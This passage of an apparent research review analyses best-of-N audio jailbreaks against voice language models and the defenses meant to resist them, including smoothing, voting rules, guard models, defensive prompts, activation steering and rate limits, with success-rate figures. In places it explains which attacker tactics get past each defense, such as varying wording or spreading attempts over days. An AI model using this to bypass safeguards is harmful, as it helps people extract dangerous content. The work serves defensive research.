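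The theory doesn't transfer exactly, because a voice model both works out what the person said and decides whether to help. Best-of-N succeeds when a change to the audio leaves the request understandable but changes the model's decision. To resist this attack, the defender wants refusals to stay as consistent as understanding does when the sound changes. If a model's refusals never depended on speed, pitch or background sound, changing the sound would no longer help the attacker, so a random purifier would add nothing.

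Gao and colleagues suggest looking for randomness that affects only hostile inputs. This might conceivably work against an optimized perturbation, which is a separate signal added to the speech. It is hard to see how it could work against a plain spoken request, where the sentence itself is hostile.

### Fixing the random numbers

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible. A company could do this by picking one set of changes at random and applying it to every recording, for instance always raising the speed by 7%, lowering the pitch by a semitone and adding the same faint noise. Computer scientists call this fixing the seed, after the starting number a program uses to generate random values.

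Suppose a deterministic model answers 1% of all changed versions of a request. An attacker with 100 attempts can either resend the same file or make a new changed version each time.

| Defense | Same file 100 times | New copy each time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | 1% | 63% |
| Fresh random change | 63% | 63% |

A fixed seed removes the gain from resending the same audio, but it does not stop an attacker from sending new copies, each changed differently. Best-of-N has always worked this way, so a fixed seed does not address the main threat. Best-of-N also succeeds at temperature 0, which supports the view that the attacker's changes provide enough variety.

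Determinism also means that an attack that works once will keep working. Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had already worked, and at temperature 0 most of them either kept working or kept failing. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate was similar at both temperatures, 51.7% at temperature 0 and 46.0% at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 an attacker can quickly find out which prompts are dependable and share them. A random defense would make a shared recording less reliable, as in the example where success per replay fell from 15% to 1.5%. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about people who retry or people who share working files.

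If attackers learn a fixed seed, they can also optimize a perturbation for one known change, as the DiffPure results illustrate. With a fixed seed, randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee, which depends on the noise being random. Lucas and colleagues leave open how much keeping the seed secret would help.

They do identify one clear benefit of deterministic defenses, which are easier to test. They examined a defense called k-Winners-Take-All by checking a grid of evenly spaced points around each picture. The grid found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, compared with 63% for one run of a standard optimized attack, so the defense had made weaknesses harder to find without removing them. A developer could similarly test a deterministic voice model on a grid of the six audio settings. Five values for each would give 15,625 combinations per request. The grid could still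 miss some successful attacks, since even inaudible differences between files can change the result.

A company could calculate the seed from the recording and a secret key. Identical files would then always get the same change, so an attacker would gain nothing by resending a file. Different files would get different changes that an outsider could not predict, so attackers would have no single change to study. But altering one audio sample by the smallest possible amount would produce a new seed, and so a new random change. An attacker could then get 100 fresh draws from 100 files that sound exactly the same.

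## Can several changed copies be combined so that repetition stops paying?

If a defense makes only one changed copy of each recording, an attacker needs only one lucky draw to succeed. A defender could require more than one by making several changed copies of each incoming recording, running the model on all of them, and comparing the replies before sending anything back.

### Three decision rules

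Suppose the defender makes k copies and the model answers each one with probability p. The system then needs a rule for turning the replies into one decision. It can make do with a single copy and send back whatever the model replies. It can follow the majority and answer only if the model answered more than half of the copies. Or it can require unanimity and answer only if the model answered all of them. If the copies succeed or fail independently, like separate coin tosses, the attacker's chances per query are:

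single copy: p

majority: the sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j) over every j above k/2

unanimity: p^k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j copies out of k. For p = 0.1 and k = 5, the majority sum is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.86%.

| Rule | Success in one query | Success within 1,000 queries | Queries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 10% | almost 100% | 7 |
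| Majority of five | 0.86% | 99.98% | 81 |
| All five | 0.001% | about 1% | about 69,000 |

In a test with one query per request, the majority vote would look very effective because it cuts the attacker's chance by a factor of nearly 12. But a program that keeps trying can easily make 81 queries. Unanimity does far better because each extra copy multiplies the attacker's chance by p. Even so, the chance rises to about 7% over the 7,200 attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed. A majority vote needs about 17 copies to reach similar odds.

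Majority voting also helps only when p is below one half, because it makes the model's more frequent response even more likely. If the model answers 60% of copies, a majority vote over five copies lets the request through 68% of the time. At 80% per copy, that rises to 94%, and adding copies raises it further. Requiring the model to answer all five copies never raises the attacker's chance above p, but at 80% per copy it still lets through 33% of queries.

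### Copies of a request share its words

The calculation above assumes independence, which is doubtful because every copy contains the same sentence, along with whatever the attacker did to the recording. Let q be the chance that the model answers one changed copy of a particular recording. Some recordings have a higher q than others, and p is the average. Under unanimity with five copies, the attacker's chance per query is then

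average of q^5, which is at least p^5

Suppose that one in 20 of the attacker's recordings has a q of 90% and the rest have a q of about 6%. The average is still 10%, but requiring unanimity now lets through about 3% of queries instead of 0.001%. An attacker who sends 100 different recordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

Some evidence suggests that copies with changed sound would behave almost independently. When Hughes and colleagues replayed successful recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash with the request sped up by 10%, the recordings did no better than new random copies. A recording that gets through by luck in one copy would then rarely get through in four others. A unanimity rule with speed changes of about 10% might therefore stop much of the success that best-of-N gets from sound alone, though this extrapolates from replays on a single model.

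Persuasive wording is harder to stop because it is present in every copy. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced semantic smoothing, which rewrites a text prompt several times, for example by paraphrasing or summarizing it, and takes a majority vote over the replies. Pratap and colleagues tested it with seven rewrites of each jailbreak prompt. The seven tended to all succeed or all fail, and the average jailbreak success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%. If all seven copies always agree, the three decision rules give the same result and the extra copies add no protection.

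An attacker facing a unanimity rule would therefore probably do better to vary the words than the sound, for example with Hughes and colleagues' spoken prefixes.

### False refusals, computing and delay

Requiring unanimity also makes harmless requests more likely to fail. If the model wrongly refuses 3% of changed copies of harmless requests, the chance that it refuses at least one of five is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. The next table shows how both kinds of error change with the number of copies, again assuming independence and a 10% chance that the model answers a harmful copy.

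| Copies, all of which must get an answer | Harmful request answered within 1,000 queries | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 3% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 6% |
| 3 | 63% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 14% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 19% |

The 14% may be too high, since refusals of harmless requests can be correlated too. If the model always refuses the same 3% of requests because they contain an alarming word, using five copies adds no further refusals. Correlation therefore reduces the extra refusals that unanimity causes as well as the protection it provides. But real models may refuse more than 3% of harmless requests to begin with. The ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested refused 17.1% without any defense, which would rise to 61% with five independent copies.

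A majority vote would instead reduce false refusals, from 3% to about 0.03% with five independent copies. If the copies were independent, the 17-copy majority would be better than unanimity over five, because it would give about the same protection with almost no false refusals. It would, however, need more than three times as much computing.

Even a few copies add substantial computing, because the model has to process each one. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports running times of 0.7 seconds for one copy of a text prompt, 1.6 seconds for two and 7.7 seconds for ten. A company could shorten the wait by running the copies in parallel, but it would still pay for all of them. A voice assistant also cannot start speaking until it has enough of each reply to make the decision, and a pause of several seconds would disrupt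 a conversation.

The system also needs a judge, usually a list of refusal phrases or another language model, to decide whether each reply counts as an answer. The judge's mistakes can distort the vote. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that heavily changed prompts often made a model reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several common judges count such a reply as a jailbreak. Harsh audio changes could cause the same problem by making a voice model reply that it did not understand.

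### Votes over changed text

SmoothLLM is the best-known defense of this kind for text. It takes a majority vote over the replies to several copies of a prompt, each with randomly changed characters, and returns a random reply from those that agree with the majority. With more than six copies and random character swaps, it reduced the success rate of an optimized suffix on Vicuna, an open text model, from 98% to below 1%.

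Even two copies reduced the success rate to 13.9%. With two copies, "more than half" means both, so this was a small test of requiring unanimity. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 for prompts in ordinary language.

Robey and colleagues also tried a unanimity rule with more copies, where the vote counts as harmful only if every copy produces a harmful reply. By their description, the system answers the original prompt whenever the vote is safe. If so, an attacker would often get the undefended model's reply, which is hard to reconcile with the good protection they report.

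A later defense, RESTA, avoids the need for a judge. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. It works in these steps:

1. Convert the prompt into vectors, as the language model normally does.
2. Make ten copies and add different random noise to the user's part of each.
3. Let each copy propose the next token of the reply, and choose the most common proposal.
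4. Add that token to all the copies and repeat until the reply has 20 tokens.
5. Generate the rest of the reply from the original vectors, without noise.

Voting on only the first 20 tokens reduces computation, and it makes sense because a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. RESTA might suit voice models, since their language models also receive vectors, but Hase and colleagues tested it only on text.

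DR-Smoothing, another method, by Lin and colleagues, changes characters or words in each copy and then repairs the text, for instance by paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal sentences. They tested it on a version of Vicuna with 7 billion parameters, while Hase and colleagues used one with 13 billion. The table shows the results for optimized suffixes and for readable prompts written by another language model, and how often Vicuna followed harmless instructions correctly.

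| Model and defense | Optimized suffix succeeds | Readable prompt succeeds | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, no defense | 94% | 84% | 47% |
| Vicuna 13B, SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B, RESTA with strong noise | 2% | 30% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B, no defense | 95% | 98% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B, SmoothLLM | 9% | 52% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B, DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 37% |

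All three defenses stopped nearly all of the optimized suffixes, but a substantial share of the readable prompts still worked. SmoothLLM also halved the model's ability to follow instructions. RESTA kept more of that ability with weaker noise (44%), but half of the readable prompts then succeeded. DR-Smoothing had the best balance between stopping jailbreaks and following instructions, though Lin and colleagues trained a small network to choose its repair method, partly by rewarding it for stopping jailbreaks.

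Plain spoken requests resemble the readable prompts more closely, since neither contains a computed signal. But a plain spoken request may lack the persuasion that a readable jailbreak prompt uses. A model could refuse the plain request in nearly every copy, and then the vote would work well.

### Votes against repeated attempts

Most of these results come from attack prompts prepared in advance. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who optimized a suffix against an approximation of SmoothLLM but did no better than an ordinary attacker. Lin and colleagues let a language model revise its readable prompts while attacking the defended system directly. On Vicuna, this raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 20% to 22% against DR-Smoothing. Such an attacker makes several attempts, but these figures do not measure how success grows with the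 number of queries.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested that directly for semantic smoothing. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of three open text models, using a strong text attack and 100 attempts per request. The defense made five paraphrased copies for every attempt and took a majority vote.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the vote cut the success rate per attempt from 50% to 33%, but the share of requests answered at least once in 100 attempts fell only from 95% to 93%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate per attempt also fell by a third, and the share answered at least once fell from 96% to 92%. So blocking a third of the successful attempts barely hindered an attacker who could try 100 times. The vote was much more useful on Gemma 2 9B, where the share answered at least once fell from 97% to 54%.

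The defense might do worse in a real deployment, because Zhang and colleagues gave its judge the original harmful request, which the attack would normally have disguised. Requiring unanimity might not have protected the first two models either. If each copy has a 50% chance of getting an answer, all five get one about 3% of the time, and 100 attempts have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

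No comparable test appears to exist for a voice model. *SmoothGuard* (2025) proposes combining random noise with clustering for multimodal models, which take inputs besides text. The closest result outside text is Lucas and colleagues' test on images, where majority votes over noisy copies also became less effective under repeated attempts unless the random numbers were fixed.

### Votes over noisy transcripts

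Speech recognition researchers had already combined noisy copies of a recording, but to protect the transcript rather than to enforce refusals. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) added random noise to several copies of a recording and transcribed each one. Voting on whole sentences was almost useless, because 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. They instead used ROVER, which lines up the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position.

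DeepSpeech2, an older recognition system, got 63% of the words wrong from a single copy at the louder of two noise levels. Word-by-word voting over 16 copies reduced this to 50%. Extra training on noisy speech helped much more, cutting the error to 16% with one copy and 12% with 16 copies. Voting over more than about 50 copies took too long to be practical.

Olivier and Raj then attacked the defended system with optimized perturbations, averaging over the random noise as an adaptive attacker would. They could still force it to produce nearly all of a chosen sentence, but the perturbation had to be much louder, with about 80 times as much power. This lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 decibels to 8. The defense is therefore useful against hidden commands, but Olivier and Raj did not test it against repeated attempts.

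*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) later tested Whisper and found a similar benefit and a clear drawback. For one of the smaller Whisper models, noise-based smoothing reduced the word error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on ordinary speech.

If this kind of voting works on a plain spoken request, it produces a more accurate transcript of the harmful words. The language model still has to either answer or refuse the request.

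### Why certificates do not cover plain spoken requests

Some smoothing methods come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain kind and size can change the result. The usual certificate for noise relies on the defender adding noise much larger than the attacker's perturbation. The noisy versions of the original and perturbed recordings are then almost alike, so the model's outputs for them must be similar on average.

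Olivier and Raj (2021) prove a version of this for transcripts. Suppose a share c of noisy copies, more than half, give a transcript close to some sentence. More than half of the noisy copies will still do so after any perturbation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(c)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(c) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction c of the area to its left. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the audio samples.

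With σ = 0.02 and c = 90%, R is about 0.026 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Spread evenly over the 96,000 samples of a six-second recording, this allows a change of about 0.00008 per sample. If a typical sample has a value of 0.05, making the recording 10% louder (less than 1 decibel) is a change about 60 times the limit. The changes in a best-of-N copy are usually far larger. Establishing even this narrow guarantee for one recording takes thousands of runs of the model.

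A wider limit would not solve the problem, because the certificate guarantees that the model's decisions are consistent, not that they are correct. If the model answers most noisy copies of a harmful request, the certificate can only guarantee that it also answers most noisy copies of very similar recordings. A plain spoken request contains no perturbation, so the certificate offers no protection against it.

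SmoothLLM's certificate has a similar gap, though its condition is different. It assumes that the attack depends on a suffix, and that the model always refuses once enough of the suffix's characters change. A request in ordinary language has no such suffix, and Pratap and colleagues point out that the certificate gives no guarantee when this condition fails. Assuming that the model always refuses also rules out the rare compliant replies that best-of-N searches for.

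Lin and colleagues prove a more general result that applies to any majority vote over independent copies. The system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance that the model refuses a single copy is at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

For a 99% guarantee with ten copies, the model must refuse each copy at least 98% of the time. With five copies, the required refusal rate exceeds 100%, so the formula can't provide a 99% guarantee, though a five-copy vote may still do well in practice. The guarantee applies to a single query. If the system fails at the 1% rate the guarantee allows, an attacker with 100 independent queries has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

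## Which other defenses lower the success of repeated attempts?

Other defenses work without changing the audio. Some try to recognize a harmful request from the recording, a transcript, the model's internal activity or the reply. Others limit how often someone can send requests.

A guard's protection against repeated attempts depends on whether it misses copies at random or always misses the same requests. Consider a guard that misses 5% of harmful requests, in front of a model that answers 1% of attempts. If the guard misses copies of each request at random, the chance of success per attempt drops from 1% to 0.05%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one answer falls from 63% to 5%, but over 7,200 attempts it is still 97%. If the guard instead catches every copy of 95% of requests and no copy of the other 5%, repeating a request it catches never gets that request through. A test with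 one attempt per request would show the same 5% miss rate in both cases.

### Twenty versions of each request

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues also tested two such defenses on their ten open models, which have 3 to 30 billion parameters. They added 100 harmless spoken requests to the 100 harmful ones to measure the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a system refuses.

The two best-of-N attacks both used N = 20. The signal attack made random edits to a finished recording, such as changing its speed or adding noise. The speaker-style attack used a speech synthesizer to say the request again in a different style. The options were ten languages, three accents, seven emotions, three ages, two genders and three speaking rates, which makes 3,780 combinations.

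The speaker-style attack changes the words as well as the sound, because a translation program supplied the text for the nine languages other than English. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, so a model with weaker refusal training in Korean, for example, could fail for that reason alone. Feng and colleagues list which languages and voices appear among the successes, but that does not separate the effect of language from the effect of voice.

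| Defense | One unaltered recording | Signal best-of-N | Speaker-style best-of-N | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| Audio guard model | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive system prompt | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The system prompt did far better than the guard, but its benefit also looks larger in a single-attempt test. It prevented 96% of the successes when each request had one recording, compared with 90% under the signal attack and 79% under the speaker-style attack.

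Nobody seems to have tested the prompt against thousands of attempts. A power law with the typical exponent of 0.3 would raise the signal attack's success rate from 2.2% at 20 attempts to about 52% at 7,200. Results with the prompt at 1 and 20 attempts fit a lower exponent of 0.14, which gives 19%. These forecasts are too far apart to rely on, but both are much higher than 2.2%.

### Why the guard model did so little

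The guard, VoiceSHIELD-Small, classifies each recording before it reaches the voice model. If the guard blocks a recording, the user gets a fixed refusal. A Whisper encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a small classifier uses their average to label the recording (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *VoiceSHIELD-Small*). On the paper's own test clips, the guard caught 97.7% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.15% of the safe ones.

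The training data probably explain much of the difference. The malicious clips are mostly attacks on a voice assistant itself, such as orders to ignore its instructions or attempts to extract a password. The safe clips include requests for the weather or a timer. A request for harmful information doesn't closely resemble either group. When Feng and colleagues used spoken prompts that told the model to override its rules, the guard cut the success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%, but for plain requests the rate fell only from 7.1% to 4.4%.

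Ranjan and colleagues also trained the guard only on studio recordings of English speech, while 86% of the speaker-style recordings were in other languages. Background noise may be a problem too, since it was significant in four of the seven malicious clips that the guard missed in its own test.

On unaltered recordings, the guard stopped about four in ten of the harmful requests that the models would have answered, and about one in six of the harmless ones. If it missed the other harmful requests at random, an attacker would need only about 1.6 times as many attempts for the same result, which is a small obstacle to an attack that already makes 20.

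### What a defensive prompt costs

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives with every request. Feng and colleagues wrote one that tells the model to refuse to give operational guidance for harmful acts. It acts on the model's decision and applies to every copy of a request, whatever the language or background noise.

The prompt also tells the model to answer harmless requests normally, including educational or fictional ones about sensitive topics. Even so, the models refused more than a third of the harmless requests they had answered without the prompt. Some of the test requests mention subjects such as drugs or fraud, so the refusal rate would probably be lower for everyday questions.

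The trade-off varied widely between models. On Voxtral Small, the prompt cut the success rate of signal best-of-N from 40% to 2% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 51%. On the 7-billion-parameter MiDashengLM, it cut the attack's success rate from 37% to 7% and raised refusals only from 5% to 14%. On the smaller MOSS-Audio model, speaker-style attacks succeeded 22% of the time with the prompt, up from 12% without it, even though the model refused 75% of harmless requests. With 100 requests per model, that increase could be partly due to chance.

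### Checking the reply

An output classifier checks the model's reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. The sound of the request does not directly affect this check, so the classifier avoids the problems that noise and accents cause for VoiceSHIELD-Small.

Peng and colleagues tested two output classifiers and three defensive prompts against up to 600 best-of-N copies of each request. The averages below are across the 12 models they tested.

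| Defense | What it acts on | One unaltered recording | Up to 600 altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Reply | 0.4% | 37.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Reply | 12.6% | 42.0% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | Model's decision | 11.9% | 40.8% |
| FigStep prompt | Model's decision | 9.2% | 30.4% |
| AdaShield prompt | Model's decision | 9.4% | 30.2% |

Llama Guard 3 seemed nearly perfect on single attempts, but more than a third of the requests succeeded when the attacker could try 600 times. Even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. If every request had a 0.4% chance of success on each attempt, 91% would succeed within 600 attempts.

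Some of the 37.8% may be false alarms by GPT-4o, which judged the replies that Llama Guard let through. The two systems may also judge harm by different standards, since GPT-4o applied OpenAI's usage policy. But defensive prompts had similar results without Llama Guard. They roughly halved the single-attempt success rate, and best-of-N still succeeded on at least 30% of requests.

The defenses slowed the attack. Among the requests that still succeeded, the average number of attempts rose from 57.7 to 118.1 with Azure's classifier, and to between 88 and 106 with the three prompts. The output classifiers had little effect on the models' answers to harmless spoken quiz questions, while AdaShield lowered accuracy by up to 6.3%. An output classifier therefore interferes less with ordinary use, but the AdaShield and FigStep prompts stopped more of the best-of-N attacks.

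A live voice service has less time to check a reply, because it starts speaking before it has finished composing. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live describes one solution. The service checks the user's speech and its own reply during the conversation, and it can interrupt the reply, play a safety message or end the call. The card gives no success rate for repeated attempts.

### Transcribing before checking

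A transcript leaves out speed, pitch, volume and background music. If a speech recognizer produces the same transcript for every altered copy of a spoken request, a text model at temperature 0 gives the same reply each time. In principle, transcription therefore comes closer than random audio changes to removing the variation between replies that best-of-N depends on.

In practice, the transcripts would not all be identical. The harmful requests that Feng and colleagues used average about 14 words. At the 1.9% word error rate they measured for mild changes, about three-quarters of copies would be transcribed perfectly if errors were independent. Harsher changes would cause more errors and more varied transcripts. These errors could give the attacker back some variety, since the text version of best-of-N also uses random misspellings.

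Transcription also leaves the harmful words in place, so something still has to recognize them. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses on Qwen2-Audio, including Whisper as a preprocessing step, presumably so that the model would work from the transcript. The share of unsafe replies fell from 42.5% to 3.2% on harmful dialogues with several speakers. It hardly changed on spoken versions of text jailbreaks (12.6% to 12.2%) and rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on a set with varied voices and spelled-out words. The transcripts may have made some of those requests easier to understand.

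*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses two classifiers. One detects sounds that a transcript would miss, such as a child's voice, a cloned celebrity voice or gunfire. The other checks a Whisper transcript for harmful content. Simple rules combine their scores, so a company can, for example, block misinformation in a celebrity's voice without blocking every celebrity voice.

Kang and colleagues prepared the text classifier for transcription errors by turning text into speech and transcribing it back. The full system classified 87.1% of recordings correctly across seven test sets, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 acting as a judge. It took 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 for Gemini, though Gemini's time includes communication with Google's servers.

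These results are for one decision per recording. On recordings from *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, the guard was right 89.3% of the time. If all its errors were missed attacks and it missed each copy independently, an attacker with 20 copies would have a 90% chance of getting at least one past it, though the model might still refuse the request. The chance could be much lower in practice, because the copies have nearly the same transcript and the guard may judge them alike. Running the guard on 20 altered copies of each request would measure the real chance.

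*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) trains a guard to judge the audio directly, using attacks that combine speech with other speech or sounds. The guard also stopped two other kinds of audio jailbreak that were not in its training data, including edited speech. That is encouraging compared with VoiceSHIELD-Small, but the comparison used prepared recordings and did not measure how attack success grows with the number of attempts.

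### Acting on the model's internal state

Some defenses change a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as it generates a reply. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes one called SARSteer, which finds a direction in the activations associated with refusal and shifts them in that direction when a request appears harmful. It does not require retraining the model.

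AEGIS, a defense from September 2026, starts from the finding that jailbreaks can work even when a voice model's internal activity shows that a request is harmful. Liao and colleagues collected harmful recordings that had gotten unsafe replies from six voice models, along with harmless recordings. For each layer of each model, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did this increasingly well in the middle and later layers, yet the models still gave almost no probability to words that begin a refusal.

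AEGIS uses that information in two steps. A small network in a middle layer computes a risk score g between 0 and 1 from the internal vector h. If the score is above a threshold, small added networks in later layers change their own vectors:

h ← h + α × g × B(A(h))

A and B are small matrices that Liao and colleagues trained to produce refusals, and α sets the strength of the change. The system raises α until the reply meets a preset criterion for refusal. Most harmless requests stay below the threshold, so their replies do not change.

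Averaged over six models and three sets of jailbreaks, AEGIS cut the unsafe reply rate from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left one set out of the training and tested on it, the average was 2.6%. AEGIS transferred least well to the left-out sets on Voxtral Small, where the rate was still 10.3% on one set and 13.2% on another.

The next table compares methods on Qwen2-Audio, with AEGIS again tested on sets left out of its training. The last column gives the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. Qwen2-Audio initially refused 36.8% of them.

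| Defense | Spoken text jailbreaks | Varied voices and spelled-out words | Dialogues with several speakers | Added refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

The risk score seems to account for most of AEGIS's advantage for ordinary users. When Liao and colleagues removed it and applied the changes to every request, refusals of harmless requests rose by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points with the score.

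All these results come from fixed recordings, with no best-of-N attack and no attacker who adapts to the defense. Llama Guard let through only 0.4% of requests in a single-attempt test, but 37.8% succeeded within 600 attempts. AEGIS might do better, because its risk score comes from a layer where harmful requests remained recognizable even when the jailbreak had worked. Repetition would help the attacker little if the score stayed high for every altered copy of a request, but Liao and colleagues did not test that. They also used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, so any harmful reply it missed counted as safe.

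AEGIS and SARSteer need access to the model's internals, so a company can use them on its own model, but an outside developer building on a closed service cannot.

### What each success costs the attacker

A defense that cannot stop an attack may still make it too expensive. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for one answer to a given request.

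Feng and colleagues measured how long each attack takes, including the time to prepare the audio, query the model and judge the replies. Dividing that time by the success rate gives the average time per harmful request answered. The last column uses the same attack times with the success rates under the defensive prompt, so it is approximate.

| Attack | Time per request | Time per success, no defense | Time per success, defensive prompt |
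|---|---|---|---|
| One unaltered recording | 3.3 seconds | 47 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Role-play framing, one attempt | 11.9 seconds | 32 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Signal best-of-N | 58.5 seconds | 4.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Speaker-style best-of-N | 74.8 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 13 minutes |

A single role-play attempt, which rewrites the request as a scene in which the model plays a character, succeeded on 37.6% of requests. This was a higher success rate than trying 20 signal variants achieved. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of the 100 requests has little reason to use best-of-N. It is more useful to someone who wants an answer to one particular request that the model keeps refusing.

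Peng and colleagues call attacks that take 100 seconds or more impractical in the real world, which seems too optimistic because a program can run the attack unsupervised. Even 44 minutes of computer time per success would not deter many people. The extra attempts matter more if the company notices them.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A service can also cap the number of attempts. Suppose it could recognize every copy of a request and stop a user after a fixed number of refusals. Hughes and colleagues' 59% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro after 7,200 attempts, combined with a power-law exponent of 0.3, gives these estimates:

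| Attempts allowed per request | Estimated attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 7,200 | 59% |

The figure for 10 attempts is the least certain, because the power law works best for large numbers of attempts. But a limit of 10 would probably lower the success rate more than most of the defenses above, and it would not change how the model responds to a first request.

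An ordinary rate limit would not be enough. At 3.3 seconds per attempt, 7,200 attempts take less than seven hours, and a slower attacker could spread them over a week. The service would have to detect nearly identical requests. Comparing transcripts should work well, since best-of-N doesn't change the words, but comparing audio files would fail because every copy has a different waveform. To catch translated or reworded requests, the service would have to compare their meaning.

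People also repeat themselves for innocent reasons, particularly when a voice assistant mishears them or wrongly refuses. Counting only refused requests would avoid punishing people the system had misheard. But with a 17% refusal rate on harmless requests, many harmless users would still accumulate refusals, and a defensive prompt that raised the rate to 46% would make a strict limit on refusals hard to use.

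Published tests of near-duplicate detection against audio best-of-N are hard to find, but providers describe more general penalties for repeated abuse. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* explains that classifiers rate the risk of each request to GPT-5. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can also attach an identifier to each user, including in live voice sessions, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization.

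These measures have gaps. The identifiers are optional, and developers have to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. The guide currently lists only biology and chemistry as subjects in which OpenAI may restrict identifiers for suspicious activity. The GPT-Live system card likewise mentions degrading the service for repeated abuse in its discussion of biological and chemical risks. Neither document mentions comparing a request with earlier refused ones.

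Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is broader and treats attempts to get around safety protections as violations in themselves. Repeated violations can lead to account restrictions. For developers who use Gemini, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists temporary usage limits, suspension and, for serious violations, permanent account closure.

Enforcement depends on what the company records. According to the 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts from prompt logging for abuse monitoring, and other customers could apply to opt out. A slow best-of-N attack from an account without this logging would be harder to find afterwards, though a classifier could still block individual requests.

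None of these limits apply to someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. That person can make as many attempts as their computer allows, and can remove the guard, the system prompt or the added networks. Such defenses can therefore protect a service built on one of the ten models that Feng and colleagues tested, but not the model itself.
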